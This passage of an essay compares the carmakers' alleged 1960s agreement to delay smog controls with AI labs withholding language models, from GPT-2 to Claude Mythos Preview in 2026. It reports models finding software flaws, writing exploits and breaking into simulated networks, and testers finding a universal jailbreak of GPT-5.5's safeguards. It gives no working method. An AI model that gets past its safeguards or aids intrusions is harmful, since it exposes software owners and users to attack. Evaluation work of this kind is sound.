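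Exhaust emissions were harder to control. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide remain when fuel does not burn completely, so a control has to complete the burning. Engineers could feed the engine more air per unit of fuel, but too much air made it misfire and stall. They could also pump air into the hot exhaust and finish the burning there, with a flame or a catalyst. More complete combustion tended to make nitrogen oxides harder to control.

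### The joint programme

In 1952 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit published a study of Los Angeles smog, and California officials soon pressed carmakers to reduce emissions. The companies responded with a joint research programme. In July 1955 they signed a cross-licence that let each of them use the others' patents on emission controls without paying. They also exchanged technical information through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association.

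The companies fitted crankcase controls to 1961 models sold in California and to 1963 models nationwide. They added exhaust controls to 1966 models in California, where the law by then required them, and to 1968 models elsewhere, when federal standards took effect.

### What the Justice Department alleged

The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the department also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them. The department charged that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing emission controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders.

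Fifteen states set out the details in August 1970, in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). The carmakers' lawyers complained that the suits that followed the government's had copied its allegations almost word for word, so the states' version is a good guide to the original. The states alleged that the companies had agreed to:

- do all their work on emission controls without competing
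- fit the equipment only on a date they had all accepted
- judge outsiders' patents jointly, and insist that any outsider who licensed one of them give the others equally good terms
- limit publicity about their research.

The states alleged that the companies agreed to at least three delays but described only two, both involving crankcase controls. They claimed that in 1961 the companies agreed to keep the device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although the companies could have fitted it to 1962 models and some were willing to. In late 1962 and 1963, the companies allegedly agreed to delay an improved version that the California board had indicated it would require.

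The first of these claims is plausible, because the same companies were already selling cars with crankcase controls in California. A one-year delay would also have had a lasting effect, since most cars built without the device would have kept polluting for as long as people drove them.

### Why an agreement made waiting safer

A firm that shelves a product alone risks a rival launching it first. In the earlier worked example, shelving paid only if the chance of that was below one third. If every capable rival has promised to wait, and the firm believes them, that chance is close to zero.

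Unlike the product in that example, smog controls appealed to few buyers. They made a car more expensive and could make it run worse, while most of the benefit went to other people breathing the same air. If only one carmaker had fitted them, it would probably have won few customers, but it would have shown regulators that the equipment worked. Regulators could then have required it of every carmaker.

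The free cross-licence also removed much of the reward for being first. Suppose the law had required a device on every new car, one carmaker had held the patent, and its rivals had built half of the 8.6 million passenger cars made in the United States in 1966. A royalty of $1 a car would have earned the patent holder $4.3 million that year. (The share and the royalty are invented.) Under the cross-licence, its rivals could have used the device for free, even if they had done no research.

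The agreement on outsiders' patents similarly kept an inventor with a good device from offering one carmaker an advantage over the others, so no carmaker had much reason to pay extra for it.

### The suppliers who broke the delay

A 1959 California law led to exhaust limits of 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. Carmakers had to fit controls only after the board had approved at least two devices, so they did not have to fit one if nobody offered a device that passed.

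In 1961 four pairs of companies, none of them carmakers, applied for approval. Most pairs combined a parts maker with a chemical or catalyst company, such as American Cyanamid or W. R. Grace. The board approved all four systems on 17 June 1964, and Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that new cars sold in the state would need one from 1966.

Eight weeks later, on 12 August, the four big carmakers told the board that they would meet the requirement on most of their 1966 models. The board's resolutions, some of which General Motors reprinted in the appendix, give the dates:

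| Applicant | Exhaust system | Applied | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvin and Universal Oil Products | Catalytic converter | February 1961 | June 1964 |
| American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy | Afterburner | March 1961 | June 1964 |
| W. R. Grace and Norris Thermador | Catalytic converter | May 1961 | June 1964 |
| Walker and American Cyanamid | Catalytic converter | September 1961 | June 1964 |
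| Chrysler | Engine adjustments | July 1963 | November 1964 |
| Ford | Air pumped into the exhaust | September 1964 | July 1965 |
| General Motors | Air pumped into the exhaust | October 1964 | July 1965 |
| American Motors | Air pumped into the exhaust | October 1964 | July 1965 |

Ford applied within three weeks of the August announcement, so it must have done much of the work already. Its system had the same main parts as General Motors' and American Motors', as one would expect from companies that shared their research. At federal hearings in 1971, public interest groups pointed to earlier deadlines that industry had resisted and then met.

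Chrysler complicates this account because it applied eleven months before the board approved the outsiders' systems. The prospect of the requirement may have been enough to make it act, or the agreement may have been looser on exhaust controls than on crankcase controls. Neither of the two delays that the states described involved exhaust equipment. The evidence that the outsiders forced the carmakers to act is therefore mostly timing, though three applications in two months are hard to explain otherwise.

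The outsiders seem to have earned very little from this. They could sell devices for new cars only to the carmakers, which now had systems of their own. The carmakers also had a reasonable objection to buying. The board's staff noted that American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy had too little data on their device's durability beyond 12,000 miles and no final warranty, and that success would depend heavily on the carmaker that used it.

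Older cars were the other possible market, but California capped the price of a device at $65, including installation. Louis Fuller, Los Angeles County's air pollution control officer, told legislators in March 1966 that one approved device would have cost about $85 to $90. He thought that Norris Thermador could meet the cap, but that the company was reluctant to invest millions while the law still required a second approved device and might change. The carmakers' lawyers listed a later document under the heading "Effective Decertification of Exhaust Controls Not Developed by Vehicle Manufacturers".

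The suppliers sold few devices, if any, but they ended the delay. Once the board had approved the suppliers' systems, the carmakers had to fit some kind of smog control.

### The carmakers' defence

The carmakers denied breaking the law. In General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), they argued that California officials had pushed them into the joint programme, that the licence was open and free, and that nobody could develop controls without first agreeing on how to measure emissions. They also argued that they lacked the usual reason to compete because there was no demand from buyers.

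Part of this is well supported. In August 1964 the California board congratulated the four companies and thanked them for basic research and help with testing. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together. Sharing can also speed up research that no company expects to profit from doing alone.

Even an agreement on dates could have brought controls forward if each company was willing to bear the cost only when its rivals did too. But the states alleged that in 1961 some companies were ready to go ahead with controls and the agreement held them back. Sharing research does not explain why a company with a working device would need to wait.

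### The consent decree

Before suing, the government presented its evidence to a grand jury, which sat for eighteen months and was dismissed without charging anyone. The U.S. District Court's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969) describes the eight months of negotiation that followed the civil suit. On 29 October 1969, the court entered the resulting consent decree, a settlement that binds the parties as a court order. The companies did not admit wrongdoing or pay a fine.

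The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints the terms. The companies could no longer agree to delay emission controls, limit publicity about research, exchange confidential technical information or judge outsiders' patents jointly. They had to leave the 1955 cross-licence within 120 days and license its patents free to anyone who asked. They could still share basic research and testing methods.

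The decree also barred the carmakers from making joint statements to regulators, without written permission, about whether or how soon they could meet a standard. Regulators depended on the industry for much of their information about what was possible. If the carmakers all gave the same answer, a regulator might not learn that one of them could move faster.

General Motors' lawyer, Hammond Chaffetz, told a court in April 1970 that the companies had settled to free their experts and "get on with the job". They also had good reason to avoid a trial, because anyone harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the loss, and a government victory would have helped such plaintiffs prove their case. Several states and cities asked the judge to reject the settlement or add an admission of liability. The judge refused because the companies would not have settled on those terms. He also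 called the government's theory "novel and unadjudicated", so a trial would have been risky for both sides.

The private suits failed. By 1973, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs had conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay or of any conspiracy to stop outside firms from making controls. In June 1976 a federal appeals court dismissed the suits of 22 states and many other plaintiffs, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

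No court therefore decided whether the carmakers had suppressed smog controls. The concession weakens the claim that they hindered outsiders, but they could still have restrained one another. Similar claims remain hard to prove. In 2021 the same appeals court found that car dealers had too few facts to support a claim that German carmakers had conspired over diesel emissions systems (Chiem, 2021, *9th Circ. Snuffs Dealers' German Car Co. Antitrust MDL*).

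The legal penalty was light, but the carmakers lost the right to make agreements to delay smog controls. The U.S. District Court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators, but kept the ban on such agreements in place for another five years. Officials had encouraged the companies to cooperate, but this did not protect them from a lawsuit, which matters for AI labs that propose to slow down together.

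### What the agreement depended on

The agreement needed few members. Four large companies and seven smaller ones could set a date through a single trade association, and each could easily see whether another had put a smog-control device on its cars.

The agreement also depended on outsiders not developing smog controls. Entering the car industry was very expensive, but a company that knew catalysts could design an exhaust control without building a car. The carmakers judged patents jointly, which gave them some influence over what outsiders could earn, but they could not stop outsiders from inventing.

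Finally, the agreement could work only if the regulator did not approve outsiders' devices. The board tested anyone's device against a published limit, so two successful outside applicants were enough to trigger the California requirement. If the board had considered only equipment that carmakers submitted, they could have kept the requirement from taking effect by submitting nothing.

The federal government then began setting the dates itself. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90 percent by the 1975 models. The Environmental Protection Agency reported in July 1971 that carmakers had significantly increased their research since the law passed, and that within six months they had achieved lower emissions in their laboratories.

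## Language models held back before ChatGPT, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a language model between 2019 and 2022. Each decided alone, whereas the carmakers had agreed to wait.

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. To write a paragraph, the model predicts one word, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. A model that does this well enough can also summarise an article or answer questions without being trained specifically for those tasks.

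All three developers used the transformer, a design published by Google researchers in 2017 that lets a model weigh all the earlier words in a passage at once when it predicts the next. To build a similar model, a rival needed text, computer chips and skilled engineers, but not access to the model that another firm was holding back.

### GPT-2

OpenAI, then a small San Francisco lab, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. It beat the previous best results on several tests. On a test of identifying what ambiguous pronouns refer to, it scored 70.7 percent, while the previous record was 63.7 percent and people scored more than 92 percent. Its writing was unreliable. About half the passages it wrote on popular subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and it sometimes described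 fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the lab withheld the full GPT-2 model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI published a paper and a version with about 8 percent of the parameters, but not the training code or data. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give other researchers time to discuss the consequences.

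Cannibalisation cannot explain why OpenAI held back GPT-2, because the company had no older product for the model to replace. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the day after the announcement that academics who studied language had reacted mostly negatively, with some claiming that the model was nothing special or that OpenAI only wanted publicity. An honest warning and a publicity stunt would have looked much the same that February. OpenAI's later conduct is somewhat more consistent with an honest warning, since it gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions and published their findings, including results that made the model look less dangerous.

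In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. Outsiders were building similar models in the same months:

| Month in 2019 | Largest GPT-2 version OpenAI had published | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model, but kept its large versions back |
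| June | 355 million | A student in Munich worked on a full-size copy |
| August | 774 million | Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and two Brown University students published a full-size copy of GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

The Munich student's account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes some of what made copying difficult. The student had access to TPUs, Google's chips for training AI models, but the instructions for them were confusing and often out of date. Many of the problems were undocumented, and the student had to solve them by trial and error. Obstacles like these delay a capable engineer by only weeks or months.

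By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the lab had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a model of the full size. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, also decided not to release its large version, and the Grover team took a similar approach. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version as large as those already public. This voluntary restraint helped OpenAI keep full-size models off the internet, and the lab concluded that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible".

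Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown who had never worked on language models before, published their copy within days of that report. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, explains that the team adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's collection of web pages by following links from Reddit. They tried several times to get details from OpenAI, without success. Their model still scored about as well as the original on most measures of how accurately it predicted unfamiliar text. Google supplied the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, a tiny fraction of the cost of matching a rival's drug.

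The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and they had shown that it was not. They also thought that defenders needed the model, since large language models were the best tools for spotting text that similar models had written. Because OpenAI refused to publish its data, the students had built a substitute, OpenWebText, which became a standard resource for other researchers. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

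Catching up took about six months, measured to the release of the students' free copy because nobody was selling a comparable model. It could have happened sooner, since several groups could already have published one and chose not to.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, nine months after announcing it. By then others had published larger models, but OpenAI finished its planned stages to give future developers a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last step added little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that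 anyone was misusing it. OpenAI also conceded that people determined to cause harm could build such a model themselves.

It is hard to know whether the delay prevented any harm. The half-size model had been public since August and produced nearly as convincing text, yet no wave of abuse followed, so the danger at that level of quality was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable.

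Opinion on GPT-2's staged release was divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said it had not been particularly useful because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommended staged release, but it also describes a case where it failed. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model itself, and somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

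### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbot Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube. Google trained it on 40 billion words of conversation from social media and described it in a research paper in early 2020. The company asked people to judge whether replies made sense and were specific to what the user had said. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*, Meena scored 79 percent, human conversation partners 86 percent, and Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the main prize in the field for four years running, 56 percent.

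Google said it would not offer a public demonstration until it had checked Meena for safety and bias. Microsoft had shown the risk in 2016, when it had to withdraw a chatbot named Tay after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of events inside Google. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined the chatbot project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and trained it with more data and computing power. De Freitas and Shazeer wanted Google to give outside researchers access to it, build it into the Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness principles Google had adopted in 2018.

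At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations with LaMDA, which answered as Pluto in one and as a paper airplane in the other. Google did not let the public use it. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise a release, and they left late that year to found Character Technologies. Shazeer later explained that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In 2022 Character Technologies launched chatbots that imitated famous people such as Socrates.

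Google let the public try a limited version of LaMDA in 2022 through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company had considered a release that May but dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside Google. This is consistent with the app's launch if he meant a fuller release. Google fired him and said his concerns had no merit.

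Pichai maintains that Google held back because of quality. In a 2026 interview reported by PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search, latency and Google's $180bn bet*, he described the internal LaMDA as "a lot more toxic" and said Google had "a higher bar, maybe" for what it would release. Current and former employees gave the Wall Street Journal a second reason. Executives also worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of almost $283 billion in 2022. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

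The dates partly support Pichai, since Google was already refusing to release the chatbot in 2020, when no rival was close to threatening its search engine. His complaint about quality was also fair, because tools based on LaMDA recommended restaurants that did not exist. But a wrong or offensive answer would have harmed Google more than a start-up, since Google's main business depends on people trusting its answers. A high standard of quality therefore also protected Google's existing profits, which makes the two motives difficult to separate.

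OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some OpenAI employees had doubted that it would succeed, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months before, and Meta had taken down another project, Galactica. The launch was hurried, and one person told Inside Retail that OpenAI suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT then became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Google's executives had underestimated the demand, but the failure of earlier chatbots had given them some reason to.

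Google's standard for releasing a chatbot changed quickly. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" at Google. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the next day. In its first demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google said it often reconsidered its conditions for releasing products and, because of the excitement, wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect.

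After ChatGPT launched, Google could lose customers by waiting, as Gillette could after Wilkinson's launch. That risk would have pushed Google to act whether its main concern was safety or advertising.

OpenAI took nearly three years to catch up if we count from Google's refusal to release Meena in early 2020, or 18 months if we count from the LaMDA demonstration in May 2021. The longer figure probably overstates Google's lead, because LaMDA had much more training than the Meena of 2020. In NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*, Pichai says Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", though this claim is convenient for him and nobody can test it.

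Google's publications had made waiting riskier. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, and Google's paper on Meena showed competitors that a transformer trained on conversations could beat the best existing chatbots. AT&T could publish the details of its recorder and still keep other firms' machines off its lines, but Google could not control who offered a chatbot. Keeping the transformer secret might have delayed OpenAI, though probably not for long, because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them.

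Google lost its chance to be first by delaying, but the delay did not ruin the company. It renamed Bard to Gemini and added AI to products that people already used. Around May 2025, Fortune judged that OpenAI might lead in new models but lacked Google's reach among consumers. According to 9to5Google, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, in late September 2026, with access restricted at first. Nearly four years after ChatGPT, Google was still competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most capable models. Like Gillette, it could let a rival go first because it already had the customers, the money and much of the technology.

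### The first Claude

Anthropic was a much smaller company when it held back its first model than when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found it in early 2021. By the summer of 2022, it had about 50 employees and a chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, a profile for Time, that Amodei decided to keep testing Claude internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

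Anthropic first publicly explained its decision to hold back Claude in March 2023. *Core views on AI safety* says the company chose to use Claude for safety research and did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei was blunter on a podcast in 2026, when, according to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to make such systems safe.

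The two explanations agree, which counts in Amodei's favour. But both date from after ChatGPT's launch, and the first appeared in the month Claude went on sale. Neither shows what Anthropic's managers told one another in the summer of 2022. Holding back also benefited Anthropic. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety before money, and this helped set Anthropic apart from its larger competitors.

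If Amodei's account is right, his motive was unlike any in the earlier cases. Kodak and Gillette were protecting sales of an older product, but Anthropic had no older product to protect. Competition usually gives a firm a reason to launch first, but Amodei feared that launching Claude would make rivals rush out their own models.

He has compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had. In an invented example, two AI labs each earn 3 if both wait and 1 if both launch. If only one launches, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Launching earns a lab 5 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 1 instead of nothing if its rival launches. Both therefore launch and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had waited.

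The comparison describes Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's. OpenAI could hardly have thought it was breaking a valuable truce when some of its staff expected ChatGPT to fail. Anthropic had kept its chatbot private, but OpenAI had not promised to do the same.

Claude went on sale in March 2023, between three and four months after ChatGPT, which was the shortest catch-up time of the three. Amodei estimates that "probably the world gained a few months" from his decision. If ChatGPT would have appeared when it did anyway, that is close to the most the decision could have achieved, because a launch by Anthropic in summer 2022 could have started the rush only about three months earlier. A summer launch might also have attracted little notice, as BlenderBot did, in which case the delay gained nothing.

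Perrigo writes that the wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei believes the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". With only 50 people, Anthropic might have struggled to serve as many users as ChatGPT attracted, so it may not have been able to capture all of that lead anyway. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI after about three years. It focused on business customers, and in late 2025 an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, put OpenAI on the defensive.

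In 2024 Amodei was asked whether he had been right to wait. He said he suspected so, "but it's not totally clear-cut". By then he was trying to make holding back less of a disadvantage. Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures, and it hoped that competitors would feel pressure to do the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI, warned that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and argued that governments should set the limits.

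## Claude Mythos Preview, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan a general release, because the model was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic had held back a model before, but this time it gave its reasons the same day.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times.

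To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash or control the machine. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Mythos Preview reproduced a flaw and wrote a working demonstration of an exploit on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases. Cheng and four co-authors at Anthropic later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this skill was one of the main reasons for restricting the model. They were most worried that it could join several exploits into a complete attack. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

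### Access for about fifty organisations

Anthropic did not shelve the model completely. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and promised a public report within 90 days. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

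Restricted access of this kind falls between selling a technology and shelving it. OpenAI had given four research groups access to GPT-2 to study it, whereas Glasswing's members would use Mythos Preview in their ordinary work and eventually pay for it. Customers reached the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's and never received a copy, so Anthropic could decide who used it and stop anyone who misused it. Anthropic also decided which companies got better protection than their competitors, and most of the named partners were already very large.

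The case for giving defenders the model first is that they have the harder job. They have to find as many flaws as possible, fix them, and wait for users to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers can start using flaws before anyone has had time to repair them.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similarly capable models in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Axios reported in the same article that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, which it also planned to offer only to a small set of companies.

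### Scarce computing power

Some critics suspected that Anthropic was short of the computer chips it would need to serve the public, and the early prices fit this suspicion. When Anthropic put a successor on general sale in June, Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported a price of $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60 percent below that of Mythos Preview. The successor was still twice the price of Opus, Anthropic's previous top line, so Mythos Preview was about five times the price of Opus. However, high prices are only weak evidence of high costs, since a company can also charge more because customers will pay it.

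A company with no spare capacity would be unlikely to give away $100 million of usage, although fifty organisations use far less than the general public would. A shortage of chips would also have given Anthropic little reason to block requests about hacking when it sold the model's successor to everyone in June.

Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. If so, Anthropic may have given up less by withholding it than the announcement implied. The public evidence does not rule out that a shortage made the model easier to withhold without being the reason for withholding it.

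Protecting an older product is a less likely motive. A customer who moved from Opus to the new model would pay more per token, so Anthropic had little reason to fear the replacement effect.

### Publicity

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, took the opposite view on launch day, calling the restriction "necessary" in the title of his post. Much of the disagreement was about whether older models could do the same things. If they could, the argument for restricting Mythos would be much weaker.

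The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treated finding flaws and exploiting them separately. Schneier's criticism holds up better for finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

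Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for extensive searches in those months, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

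The evidence on exploits was much clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Anthropic's warning was therefore more than publicity, though the announcement surely brought it publicity too.

### OpenAI's answer after sixteen days

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on about 23 April. OpenAI cannot have built the model in sixteen days in response to Mythos Preview, so the two companies must have been working towards similar abilities at the same time.

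The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its basic test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that on the hardest of four levels, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. About two weeks earlier, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview, which is another reason to ignore a gap of a few points.

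AISI also built a simulated company network with around 20 machines. The model starts without a password and must complete 32 steps, including stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine, to reach a protected database. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two. No one was defending the network and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither result shows that they could break into a well-protected company.

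These results made the two models look equal, but AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing's members had a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported a larger lead for a newer version.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Company network, first comparison | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
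| Company network, newer Mythos version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system, newer Mythos version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Index of about fifteen tests, months ahead of trend | about 7 | 2 to 3 |

With only ten attempts, chance could explain these gaps. If the two models were equally good at the company network, a split of six against three, or one more favourable to Mythos Preview, would happen nearly one time in five. For the industrial control system, a split of three against none would happen about one time in ten. The index is better evidence because it draws on more tests, including new ones on which neither model was close to a perfect score, but its ranges are wide. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview between 3 and 13 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 between 1 and 5 months ahead.

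How long rivals took to catch up depends on the ability measured. After sixteen days, OpenAI was selling a model about as good at ordinary hacking tasks. Mythos Preview kept its lead in writing exploits, and the gap between the two models on the index was equal to roughly four months of normal progress. Graham's estimate would have been reasonable if his rivals had followed the trend, which would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about seven months, but OpenAI was also ahead of the trend.

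GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT, with safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for attacks. In six hours, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards on every harmful hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a fault in OpenAI's setup. Anyone who found a similar method could have used most of the abilities that Anthropic was withholding. Epoch AI notes that no disaster followed. This may mean the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or that few attackers got past the safeguards in the first weeks.

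Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (5 May 2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also adopted similar rules. OpenAI gave only vetted security workers access to the versions of its models with fewer safeguards, through a programme called Trusted Access. Anthropic had held back unilaterally, and OpenAI, its main rival, held back the same kind of ability without any public agreement between them.

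### Chinese and open-weight models

Safeguards and vetted access work only while the developer runs the model. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and no company can cut off their access.

By late June the most discussed of these was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved this. Z.ai did not reply to Axios.

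Government testers placed GLM-5.2 further behind. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but that it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

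The evidence on Mythos Preview suggests that finding flaws is easier than carrying out a whole attack. If so, the company tests and the government tests are consistent, because a model can match the leaders at finding flaws and still be months behind on whole attacks.

If the gap of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. That is probably too early, since Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend than the models AISI used for comparison. Still, open-weight models limit what Anthropic could achieve alone, because however long it vetted its customers, attackers could use a comparable model once someone published one.

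### Fable 5

Anthropic wrote on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it put such a model on general sale, ending a nine-week hold.

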